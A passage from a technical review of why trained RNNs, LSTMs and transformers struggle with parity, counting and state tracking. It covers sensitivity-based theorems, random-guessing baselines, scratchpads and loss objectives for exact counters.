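The nonlinear RNNs succeeded, so the data and the number of training steps were enough for some architectures. The other networks' near-zero scores mean that, trained this way, they almost never got a whole string right. The score counts only exact matches, so it doesn't measure how close they came. A network that got 97% of positions right, with independent errors, would score about 2%.

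Zuhri and colleagues scored memorization, stack operations and one of the formal-language tasks by accuracy per position instead. The benchmark's main ranking counts a task as solved at 90% under either scoring rule, so a model that gets 97% of positions right would be counted as solving a stack task but as failing almost completely on a running sum.

The training also leaves room for doubt. The search covered learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, with only one seed each. It skipped 0.003, the best rate for both models in Boesch and Wee's recall test. A network that can learn the task at just one of the three rates, and with only a third of the seeds at that rate, would count as a failure two times out of three.

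A large input alphabet may also slow learning. When Zhang and colleagues allowed all 120 permutations as inputs, every network stayed close to chance after 2,000 training steps, even on sequences of the training length. When the inputs were swaps of the same five objects, three of the recurrent versions learned to track them perfectly at that length. Tasklets uses 60 input permutations and trains for longer, so its training may have been long enough, but its results cannot show whether it was.

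The architectures also differed in ways that matter for state tracking. The LSTM and the similar GRU had four layers, while most other networks had two, although the parameter counts were comparable. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear RNN from a line of work meant to improve state tracking, was run without negative multipliers. In theory, these multipliers are important for state tracking, so the model's score applies only to this restricted version.

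Theory does not require all of these failures either. The running sum is in TC0, and the limit on transformers for $A_5$ does not specify a length at which they must fail. Why linear RNNs fail depends on which multipliers they allow and how errors build up. A follow-up could test one architecture on both tasks with five learning rates and ten seeds, and report accuracy at each position. This would take about 12 hours on the same card.

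### Tasks that random guessing can solve

A success also needs checking, because the task may be easy. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, checked tasks that other researchers had used to promote new ways of training RNNs. They gave a small RNN random weights between −100 and 100 and, without any learning, tested whether it classified 100 training strings correctly. If it didn't, they drew new weights and tested again.

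On parity with strings of 500 to 600 symbols, Schmidhuber and Hochreiter needed an average of 2,906 guesses to find a solution with one hidden unit, and 250 with a differently wired network of ten hidden units. Every network they found by guessing also classified all 100 test strings correctly. Among the methods in an earlier comparison, only simulated annealing, a more refined random search, had reached zero error on parity, and it took about 810,000 trials on strings of just 25 to 50 symbols.

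Such large weights push most units close to 0 or 1, so the network behaves much like a small automaton, and the exact values of its weights hardly matter. If random guessing takes 250 tries on average to find a solution, about one in 250 random settings solves the task, so finding one by training is not very difficult.

Training can still miss solutions that are this common. The simple RNNs that Butoi and colleagues trained only to accept or reject parity strings all stayed near chance. Those networks were much larger, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests trying a smaller network, or even random guessing, before concluding that an RNN cannot do a task.

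In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used random guessing as a baseline. They first showed that guessing beat earlier algorithms on the usual tasks, and then tested the LSTM on a problem that guessing could not solve quickly.

Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, recommend guessing weights at random as a first test of how hard a benchmark is. They made guessing less effective by adding a little noise to the parity inputs, which raised the average number of guesses needed from 2,906 to 41,400. Guessing also becomes hopeless when a task needs many weights or very precise ones, unless solutions are unusually common. The result applies only to the architecture used for guessing, so a task that is easy for one architecture may still be a useful test of another. For example, random weights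 can solve parity in a small RNN, but trained transformers rarely learn it.

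## Parity, which transformers can represent but rarely learn

Transformers can be built by hand to compute parity, so something other than capacity must keep trained ones from learning it. Researchers have found two obstacles, which are easy to confuse. The first is specific to transformers. Parity depends on every bit, and a transformer whose output depends on every bit stops working after tiny changes to its weights. The second applies to gradient training, which is any method that repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the average error. It arises when only some of the bits count and the network must discover which.

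### Sensitivity on one string, on average and as a profile

A string's sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that would change the right answer. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. The sensitivity profile lists how many strings have sensitivity 0, sensitivity 1, and so on.

The table compares parity, majority and First (whose answer is simply the first bit) on strings of three bits:

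| Task | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | Average over all 8 strings | Strings with sensitivity 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2, 0, 6, 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 8, 0, 0 |

For majority on 001, turning either 0 into a 1 changes the answer, but turning the 1 into a 0 does not.

The averages differ more as strings get longer. At 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and still 1 for First. Majority's average comes entirely from the 16% of strings where the numbers of ones and zeros differ by one. In the other 84%, changing any one bit leaves the output the same. Parity and First have no such strings at any length.

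### Why a transformer that computes parity is fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect average sensitivity to the shape of the loss, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As in Hahn's earlier proof, flipping one of $n$ bits changes the vectors at other positions only by an amount of order $1/n$, but for parity the answer has to change completely.
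2. Something must magnify this small difference. Large weights can do it, and so can layer normalization, whose divisor is tiny when the entries of a vector are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin call this magnification, multiplied over all layers, the blowup.
3. The average sensitivity $as_n(f)$ of the function $f$ that the network computes determines how much magnification it needs:
$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{Blowup}^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$
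Here $C$ grows with the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of attention heads, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all strings of length $n$. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. For majority and First, it does not grow.
4. If the weights stay the same size, the entries of some vectors must therefore get closer and closer to equal as strings get longer. A small random change to the weights pushes those entries apart. The divisor is then no longer tiny, and most of the magnification disappears, along with the sensitivity that depended on it.

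The hand-built parity transformer illustrates the last step. The sign of a number $s$ gives its answer, and on a string of 999 bits $s$ is smaller than 0.000002 in magnitude. If a slight change to one weight adds 0.0001 to $s$, the result is positive whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Layer normalization magnifies this positive value, and the network gives the same answer in both cases.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a random change of size $\rho$ to the weights. For a transformer that outputs $+1$ for even strings and $-1$ for odd ones, they prove that, however small $\rho$ is, the sharpness on long enough strings is at least about 1, provided the network's vectors are wide relative to its number of layers. The sharpness would be 1 if the changed network output 0, halfway between the two answers, for every string.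 The theorem does not imply that majority and First are fragile.

The weights that compute parity thus lie in a minimum of the loss that gets narrower as strings get longer. At any given length, a small enough change to the weights may still do no harm. The narrowing also helps explain why transformers generalize poorly to longer strings, because a network whose weights are slightly off can be right on short strings but wrong on long ones.

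### What trained networks show

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, First and the mean of the bits. Each network saw strings of a single length between 4 and 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other three tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped, as one would expect if training had reached a narrow minimum. It later declined but did not return to zero.

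Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers label strings they were not trained on. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues had reported in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2023) that transformers tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, both at random starting weights and after training. Hahn and Rofin repeated the training experiment with random functions of ten bits. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, then had it label all 1,024. The function it learned had a lower average sensitivity than the true one, and the gap was larger with fewer training strings. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings also ended in a flatter part of the loss with the network's labels than with the true ones.

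Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not reach a low error, so their results show which solutions training finds, not how often it finds them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on shorter strings with much less success. With 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, the networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% of the training examples right in five runs. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times on average, and memorizing 256 answers would have been enough to get every example right. These networks differed from Hahn and Rofin's in several ways, including a causal mask and a different position encoding, and nobody has isolated which difference mattered.

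Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real cause, because a network that can't fit its training data has a training problem. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the failure at 8 bits. The fragility theorem concerns long strings, and in Hahn and Rofin's measurements, the sharpness for parity was lowest on short ones.

Low sensitivity does not guarantee that a transformer will learn a task, either. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the results of training. The sensitivity theory applied to nine of their tasks and was right about six, including parity and majority. It was wrong about binary addition and two tasks in which the network looks up a few positions named in the input and combines the bits there. The average sensitivity of these three tasks does not grow in proportion to length, but the transformers did not learn them at the larger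 sizes.

### Strings on which no single bit matters

Average sensitivity does not distinguish a function that depends on one bit on every input from one that is insensitive on most inputs and very sensitive on a few. Kövér and colleagues therefore use the whole sensitivity profile, especially the number of strings with sensitivity zero. They treat two cases, which differ in $\epsilon$, the small constant in layer normalization's divisor. In both, the network must answer with a fixed margin of confidence.

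If $\epsilon$ is positive, each layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The effect of flipping one bit in an $n$-bit string then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so such a network can compute only constant functions once strings are long enough. The limit on magnification also limits how many different functions the architecture can compute at any one length. That number has the same upper bound for every $n$, although there are $2^{2^n}$ possible functions of $n$ bits. In practice, these limits exclude very little for strings of a few hundred bits. With two layers and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the proof bounds the effect of one flip by about 10 billion divided by $n$, times a further constant.

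If $\epsilon = 0$, magnification has no upper limit, but it is large only when a vector's entries are almost equal, and random weights seldom produce such a vector. Kövér and colleagues show that, for any fixed, long string, a random transformer will probably magnify only moderately on that string and on every string that differs from it in one bit. None of the $n$ possible flips then moves the output by more than the margin, so the string has sensitivity zero. The chance of an exception falls so quickly with length that, with probability 1, exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

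The resulting theorem covers a transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ entries, whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, it has at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. Parity and First have none. The weights that compute either task with a fixed margin at every length therefore form a set of measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume in the space of all weights, just as a line takes up no area in a square. The theorem does not exclude majority, which has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority take up a positive volume.

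This bias comes from the architecture, not merely from most Boolean functions being insensitive. When $n$ is large, a random Boolean function of $n$ bits has at least one string of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time.

### Does measure zero mean unlearnable?

Kövér and colleagues conclude from a theorem about randomly drawn weights that functions without such strings are "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. But training changes the weights, and gradient training often approaches sets of measure zero. For example, training a line $y = ax$ on points that lie on $y = 2x$ gets $a$ as close to 2 as one likes, even though a random draw has no chance of hitting 2 exactly.

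One can reply that training from a random start still has no chance of ending exactly on the solution. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small, a finite number of steps cannot carry a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Whether this matters depends on how much a near miss affects the answer. For the line, the effect is tiny. For parity on long strings, Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that a near miss usually ruins the answer. The case against learning parity at unlimited length therefore needs both the result that training misses the exact solution and the result that a near miss does harm, and the second is missing for First.

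Kövér and colleagues defend the step by comparing training to Bayesian inference, though they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian. A Bayesian learner that starts with a probability distribution over weights can never, by updating on data, give positive probability to a set of weight values that started with zero. A simpler difficulty is that training data stop at some length, so a network can fit them without being right at every length.

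First is a good test of the step, because the theorem applies to it exactly as it does to parity. Every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on First with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly, but none trained on parity reached the right sensitivity profile. In the recognition tests of Butoi and colleagues, the best transformer scored 100% on First with strings of up to 500 bits. The theorem therefore cannot explain why transformers learn First but not parity at these lengths. The two tasks do differ in average sensitivity, which at 100 bits is 1 for First and 100 for parity. Kövér and colleagues also used a small positive $\epsilon$ in their trained networks, so they did not directly test the theorem for $\epsilon = 0$.

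The success on First does not contradict the theorem. Suppose an attention head favors the first position with a score 10 higher than all the others. Its weight on that position is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1},$$

which is 98% at 500 symbols but only 2% at a million. The network reads the first bit easily at any length a tester is likely to try, and its signal still fades in the end. At any fixed length, a network that works with a positive $\epsilon$ and some confidence to spare goes on working after a tiny change to its weights, so the working weights have a positive volume. That volume shrinks to zero only as the required length grows without limit.

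The theorem gives no length at which failure must begin, but the formula shows that it can't apply to short strings. For a network with four layers and vectors of 256 entries, the formula gives about $10^{54}$ strings of sensitivity zero at 100 bits, but only about $10^{30}$ strings of that length exist. "Sufficiently large" must therefore mean more than 200 bits for this network, and it may mean far more. Because the theorem is asymptotic, it doesn't predict the result of a test at 500 bits, so a perfect score at that length wouldn't refute it.

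### Parity over a hidden subset

Many papers use "parity" for a different task, in which only $k$ of the $n$ bits affect the answer and the network must learn from examples which ones they are. In ordinary parity every bit affects the answer, so the network doesn't have to identify the relevant ones.

The search is hard because knowing only some of the hidden bits doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose the hidden bits are the first, second and fourth. The parity of the first two matches the right answer on exactly half of all strings, because the fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of every other wrong subset, whether smaller, larger or off by one position. A learner that improves its guess step by step therefore gets no sign that it is close until it has the whole subset.

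Gradient training depends on such signs. The gradient is an average over examples, and its variance across the possible hidden subsets is at most $F^2$ divided by the number of subsets. Here $F$ bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically less than a billionth of $F$. That is below the rounding error of a 32-bit number of size $F$. The limit holds for every architecture trained by gradients, including RNNs.

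Earlier theorems of this kind assumed unlimited data. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version for finite training sets, where $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. If the gradient contains small errors, chosen in the worst possible way, the network does no better after a polynomial number of steps in $n$ than if it always answered "undecided". The size of the permitted error and the number of steps depend on the amount of data.

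The difficulty comes from using the averaged gradient, not from the task itself. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns are whether each bit counts, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from roughly $n$ examples in about $n^3$ steps. Kim and Suzuki also note proofs that networks trained on one example at a time can solve the task in polynomial time. Their own theorem doesn't cover such training, because it assumes the learner works from the average over all examples.

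Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* by limiting memory instead of precision. Elimination has to store many whole examples at once, but a network in training can retain only what fits in its weights. If the weights hold much less than $nk$ bits and training makes a constant number of passes over the data, doing better than guessing requires a number of examples exponential in $k$. They also prove that a one-layer transformer within this memory limit can represent the solution.

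Transformers also struggle to learn parities from examples given in their input. Bhattamishra trained transformers to read labelled examples of a new function and then label another string, without any change to the weights. The transformers nearly matched the best possible algorithms on several simple classes of functions but performed close to chance on parities.

When parity depends on only a few hidden bits, searching for them is feasible if the string is short. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that learned this task on short strings, but from 64 bits on, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length. The task's average sensitivity is only $k$, the number of hidden bits, so sensitivity does not predict the difficulty. The number of candidate subsets does grow with length, from 56 sets of three bits in an 8-bit string to 41,664 in a 64-bit string.

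The two obstacles are mathematically related, because parities over subsets are the building blocks of all Boolean functions. If bits take the values $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits, and every function is a weighted sum of such products. Majority of three bits, for instance, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3\right).$$

The average sensitivity is the sum of each squared weight times the number of bits in its product. Here that is $3 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 3 = 1.5$, as in the table. A function with high average sensitivity therefore relies on parities of many bits.

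### How written steps remove both obstacles

A scratchpad turns parity into a series of easy questions. On 1101, the network writes the parity so far after each bit, with 1 for odd:

| Next bit | Last result written | New result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the answer is "odd". Each new result depends on two symbols, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step is also bounded for every finite automaton. When they trained a transformer to write out running parities, sharpness remained low even at lengths of around 300.

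Writing out intermediate steps also breaks up the search for a hidden subset. Wen and colleagues give the example of the string 01010, where the hidden subset is the first, second and fourth bits. The network writes 0 (the first bit), then 1 (the parity of the first two hidden bits), then 0 (the parity of all three). Once it has written the first 0, the next output depends only on the second bit, so the network can find the hidden bits one at a time. With three hidden bits among 30, each step requires a search over at most 30 positions instead of 4,060 subsets.

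Writing out the steps greatly reduces sample complexity, the number of examples needed. Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can reach perfect accuracy with a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than linearly with $n$. After training, it puts almost all of its attention at each step on the one hidden bit it needs. They also trained ordinary four-layer transformers on 30-bit strings until the models first got every validation string right. The number of examples this took grew exponentially with $k$ without written steps, but only linearly with them.

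Kim and Suzuki arrange the steps as a tree that combines the hidden bits in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. They prove that a single weight update is enough if the network receives the correct earlier results during training (teacher forcing) and the number of examples grows slightly faster than $n^2$. A fixed function in their network already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

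In one experiment, a network had to compute the parity of 32 hidden bits among 64. When trained only on final answers, it never did better than a constant output. Training it on all the intermediate results improved the early ones, but its final answers remained useless because errors low in the tree corrupted the results above them. The network succeeded with teacher forcing, and also without it when a filter blocked each level until the level below gave informative results.

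These comparisons are somewhat uneven, because writing the intermediate results for the training data requires knowing the hidden subset, and the results reveal it piece by piece. Much of the reduction in examples needed therefore comes from this extra information. Ordinary parity has no hidden subset, so the benefit there comes from the lower sensitivity of each step.

### What pause tokens do not remove

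Pause tokens alone do not make parity learnable. When London and Kanade trained transformers only on the final answer, none beat guessing at any length from 20 to 300 bits, with or without pause tokens. The pause-token network that did learn parity succeeded because it was also trained on labels indicating, for each $j$, whether the string had at least $j$ ones.

On 1101, those extra labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and alternately adding and subtracting them gives the parity, $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$. Each label is a threshold on a count, so like majority it has an average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{n}$. Transformers learn such functions more easily than parity, so the labels help guide training towards parity. The trained network still computes parity in one pass, and its answer depends on every bit, so it should remain fragile on long strings, although Hahn and Rofin's proof covers only networks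 without a causal mask.

The masked network without pause tokens was trained with running parities as extra labels, the same results that a scratchpad contains. Unlike a model with a scratchpad, it could not read its earlier results as input, so it had to compute each parity from the bits. The extra labels were meant to make the task easier, but the label at the 80th position was a parity of 80 bits, which is as sensitive as the task itself.

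## Counting, where the training loss does not favour the exact solution

Transformers rarely learn parity. LSTMs learn to count, but not exactly. Their counters make a small error at each step, and on long strings the errors add up until the answer is wrong. An exact counter is easy to build by hand, so capacity isn't the problem. When researchers compared such a counter with trained networks, the two scored almost the same on the usual training objectives, and sometimes the inexact network scored better.

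### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM updates each entry $c$ of its memory by

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current symbol and the network's previous output. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) explains how this update can count. Large weights saturate both gates at 1 and push $g_t$ to +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The update then becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + 1$ for each a and $c_t = c_{t-1} - 1$ for each b. On aaabbb the memory runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the string has as many a's as b's.

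Saturated gates tolerate small changes to the weights. The sigmoid function that sets a gate's value gives about 0.999999998 for an input of 20, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Inputs of 19 and 21 also give values that round to 1. The exact counter is therefore much less fragile than a transformer's solution to parity.

A simple RNN with tanh cannot count without limit, because tanh keeps every entry of its state between −1 and 1. With limited precision, the state has only finitely many possible values, so the network is a finite automaton. It can still count over a limited range by taking small steps, but if each *a* adds 0.01 to the state before tanh is applied, the state levels off at about 0.3, however many *a*'s follow. The GRU has the same limit because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh value. An RNN that replaces tanh with the ReLU function, $\max(0,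 x)$, has no upper bound on its state, so it can count.

### Trained counters drift

In the same study, Weiss and colleagues trained the LSTM mentioned earlier to recognize $a^n b^n$, the language of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. After training on strings with up to 100 a's, it began to accept strings with one extra b once they reached 256 a's. A GRU trained on the same task made this error from $n = 39$ on, well within its training range.

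One entry of the LSTM's memory clearly rose with the a's and fell with the b's, but its gates were not fully saturated. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, which would be off by 1 after 100 of each. The trained LSTM stayed accurate on longer sequences, so its error per a-b pair was probably a few thousandths at most.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, also found that standard training does not saturate the gates and that LSTMs miscount on strings much longer than those in training. Lan and colleagues point out in their benchmark paper that even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger counts than the few hundred at which trained networks go wrong, so limited precision does not explain the errors.

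LSTMs do have an inductive bias towards counting. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of networks that translate one string into another, found that LSTM-based networks could learn to count from a single training example. But training does not make their counting fully precise. One likely reason is that the training signal for a gate with value $f$ is proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is only about 0.001 when $f$ is 0.999, so learning slows as the gate nears saturation.

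### One hand-built network against 3,360 trained ones

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested whether the training objective also contributes to the failure. They built an LSTM that correctly predicts the next symbol of $a^n b^n$ strings for every $n$. It has three memory entries. Two hold constants, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The weights that saturate the gates are mostly 127, and most of the others are zero.

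They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the number of training strings, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights, the rule for stopping early, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They did not vary the learning rate, which often matters, but kept it at 0.001.

The training strings came from a random process that stops with probability 0.3 before each new pair of a and b. The selected network, which had the lowest validation loss, had trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and was correct up to $n = 72$. At $n = 73$, its count had leaked enough that it predicted the end of the string one b too early.

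On test strings with $n$ from 1 to 1,500, this network scored 77.3% and the hand-built one 100%. The score covers only the steps after the first b, so a network that always predicted another b would score 99.87%. The failure at $n = 73$ is therefore more informative than the 77.3%.

Both networks had almost the same cross-entropy on the training data, about 0.358. The best network trained without early stopping or weight penalties had a slightly lower cross-entropy, 0.357, but scored only 65.0% on the test.

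### Why long strings barely affect the loss

A string has $n$ of 73 or more with probability

$$0.7^{73} \approx 5 \times 10^{-12},$$

or about 5 in a trillion. The chance that 1,000 random strings include even one of them is about 1 in 200 million. The training loss therefore contains no information about such strings.

Training on unlimited strings from the same process would hardly help. If the network gave the correct symbol a probability of only one in a million at one step of every string with $n \ge 73$, the loss on each such string would rise by about 14, but the average loss per string would rise by less than $10^{-10}$. That change is too small to represent in a 32-bit number near 0.358.

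Validation was no better at detecting the error. The validation strings had $n$ from 22 to 71, but they were weighted by their probability in the random process, so strings with $n$ of 50 or more carried only about 0.005% of the weight.

Random variation in the training set can even give a wrong network a lower training loss than the exact one. On average, about six of 950 strings have 14 or more a's. If three of those six have exactly 14, a network fits the training data best by giving b a probability of 50% after the 14th a, although the true probability is 30%.

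### Penalties for large weights and for long descriptions

Researchers often add a penalty to the training loss to discourage overfitting. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Both work against the exact counter, because saturation requires large weights. The hand-built network's L2 penalty was nearly 900 times that of the best trained network, and its L1 penalty was about 15 times as high.

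Using 127 exaggerates this gap. A value of 18 would also saturate the gates in 32-bit arithmetic, but by a rough calculation the L2 penalty would still be about 20 times the trained network's.

Lan and colleagues instead propose minimum description length (MDL), an objective that adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data using it. They write each weight as a fraction, so round numbers take relatively few bits whatever their size. In their code, 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.387, or 387/1000, takes about 41. The total was about 3,920 bits for the hand-built network and 5,880 for the best trained one. Since the two fit the data almost equally well, nearly all of the difference comes from the weights.

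The researchers also calculated each objective for 2,601 variants of the hand-built network, made by moving its weights along two random directions. With MDL, the original network had the lowest value. With L1 and L2, other networks had lower values, and most of those counted incorrectly. The networks that had lower values with L2 scored 99.87%, the same as always predicting another b.

The MDL result from this map is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any random change turns round weights into long fractions, so a wrong network with round weights could also have the lowest total in its neighbourhood. The comparison with the trained network's total is more convincing.

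Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such a map cannot cover the whole space of weights. Perfect networks with low L1 or L2 loss may exist elsewhere, as may faulty networks with better MDL scores. They also studied only one language. Gradient training cannot minimize MDL directly because MDL changes in jumps, so earlier work used an evolutionary search. According to Lan and colleagues' benchmark paper, this search produced a network that is correct on $a^n b^n$ for every $n$ after training on 500 strings with $n$ up to 22. It failed on some other languages, possibly because it missed the best network.

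### Is the exact network really not an optimum?

Lan and colleagues conclude that the objective itself keeps networks from learning to count exactly. One can object that an exact counter with the right output layer minimizes the expected loss, because cross-entropy averaged over *all* strings is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The mismatch between the training loss and the exact solution comes from the finite sample and the weight penalties.

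The objection is correct, but the advantage of exact counting is too small to guide training. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the hand-built network gives each impossible symbol a probability of about 0.00006. This imprecision adds over a million times more to the expected loss than the failures from $n = 73$ on do in the example above.

If the problem is that long strings are rare, training on more of them should help. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) supports this for linear RNNs. It derives the exact conditions the weights must meet to count, and finds that networks trained on longer sequences come closer to meeting them, though they never fully do. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues was trained on strings with $n$ up to 100 and still drifted after 256. Training on longer strings may therefore only delay the failure.

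### Starting training from the exact solution

Another way to test the objective is to start with the exact weights and keep training. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, did this with a network whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = \max(0,\; U h_{t-1} + a) \quad \text{or} \quad \max(0,\; U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The first update applies to an opening bracket and the second to a closing one. The network provably keeps an exact count of unclosed brackets if and only if $a > 0$, $b = -a$ and $U = 1$.

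They first varied $a$ and $U$ slightly from these values. The exact weights worked on the longest strings, but nearby weights had a lower loss, under both squared error and cross-entropy. They then trained exact networks for 30 more epochs (passes through the data) on strings of up to 50 brackets. Before this training, the networks were right at every step of every 1,000-bracket test string. Afterwards, they were right at every step on an average of 1.2% of these strings with squared error and 2.9% with cross-entropy, in ten runs each. On new strings of up to 50 brackets, the averages were still 94.4% and 100%, so short tests would have shown little of this decline.

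The form of the output may explain why the loss favours other weights. The network passes its state through a sigmoid to indicate whether any brackets are open. At about 95% of positions some are open, so the target is 1, and a larger state brings the output closer to it. The trained values of $U$ and of $a$ relative to $b$ tended to be too high, as this explanation predicts.

The learning rate of 0.01 may also have contributed, because the Adam optimizer's first update typically changes each weight by about that much. With $U = 1.01$, an old count grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 time steps, so even one update could ruin the counter. But the loss measurements around the exact weights don't depend on the optimizer, so they remain evidence against the objective.

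A tester can apply the same method to any task with a known exact solution. It is best to continue training at several learning rates, including very small ones, and to track both the loss and the error on long strings:

| Training loss of the exact network | What happens when training continues | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower than that of trained networks | The network stays exact | Training from random weights does not find the solution |
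| About the same | The network drifts while the loss barely changes | The data contain too little information about the difference |
| Higher | The network leaves the solution and the loss falls | The sample, a penalty or the form of the output favours another solution |

In the last case, measuring the loss again without penalties on a large fresh sample helps to identify the cause. If the exact network now has the lower loss, the cause was the original sample or the penalty.

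### Why transformers find it easier to compare counts than to report them

A transformer can compare two counts with a single average, without keeping a running counter. If each a has the value 1 and each b the value −1, uniform attention gives the number of a's minus the number of b's, divided by the length. The sign shows which letter is more common at any length, which solves the majority task. Transformers learn this task well. Comparing counts is also a basic operation in C-RASP, a small programming language used to predict which tasks transformers learn in a way that generalises to longer sequences.

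Reporting a count also requires the string's length. The strings aab and aabaab have the same proportion of a's, but the first contains two and the second contains four. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) note in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that an attention layer without position encodings gives the same output for both, because repeating a string does not change the averages the layer computes.

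In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained transformers to number the letters in a row of 50 a's. Without position encodings or with RoPE, the networks got 2% of positions right, or one in 50, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. With a marker at the start of the string, the networks scored 100%. The marker makes up $1/n$ of the average at position $n$, so the average reveals the position.

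### Vector width and the number of different symbols

Yehudai and colleagues study a task where the transformer must report how many times the last symbol of a string occurs in it. If the transformer's vectors have at least as many entries as there are different symbols, each symbol can have its own entry. Uniform attention produces a histogram of the symbols, and the feedforward network reads the right entry from it. With fewer entries, the symbols' vectors overlap, so the count for one symbol is affected by the others. When there are at least twice as many symbols as entries, the error on some strings grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the length of the string.

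Another method works with much narrower vectors. The last symbol attends only to copies of itself, so with $c$ copies each receives a weight of $1/c$. A position marker on the last symbol lets the model read this weight, which the feedforward network must then invert to get $c$. This gets harder as counts grow, since 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the feedforward network's width must grow in proportion to $n$.

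In the experiments, transformers with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 entries had to count every symbol in a string. Their errors, measured relative to the average count, grew with the number of different symbols until the models did no better than guessing. Models with wider vectors, or with more layers and heads, reached that point at a larger number of different symbols.

Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp change when the number of symbols exceeds the width. They prove this for the histogram method, but not for transformers in general. Their bound for deeper networks, on a related task, requires the network's responsiveness to its input to grow with $m^{1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of symbols and $d$ the width. At a width of 64, going from 64 to 512 symbols raises $m^{1/d}$ by only 3%. In the experiments, a larger vocabulary also lowered the average count, in addition to crowding the vectors.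 In a string of 100 symbols drawn from 512, each symbol occurs 0.2 times on average, so most of the right answers are 0. A cleaner test would lengthen the strings along with the vocabulary to keep the average count fixed.

Crowding may have affected the Tasklets benchmark too. Zuhri and colleagues found that counting symbols in strings of 124 tokens was hard for nearly all of their 24 architectures. A two-layer transformer as wide as their 292-token vocabulary would have about ten times as many parameters as the ones they trained.

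### How position encodings change the result

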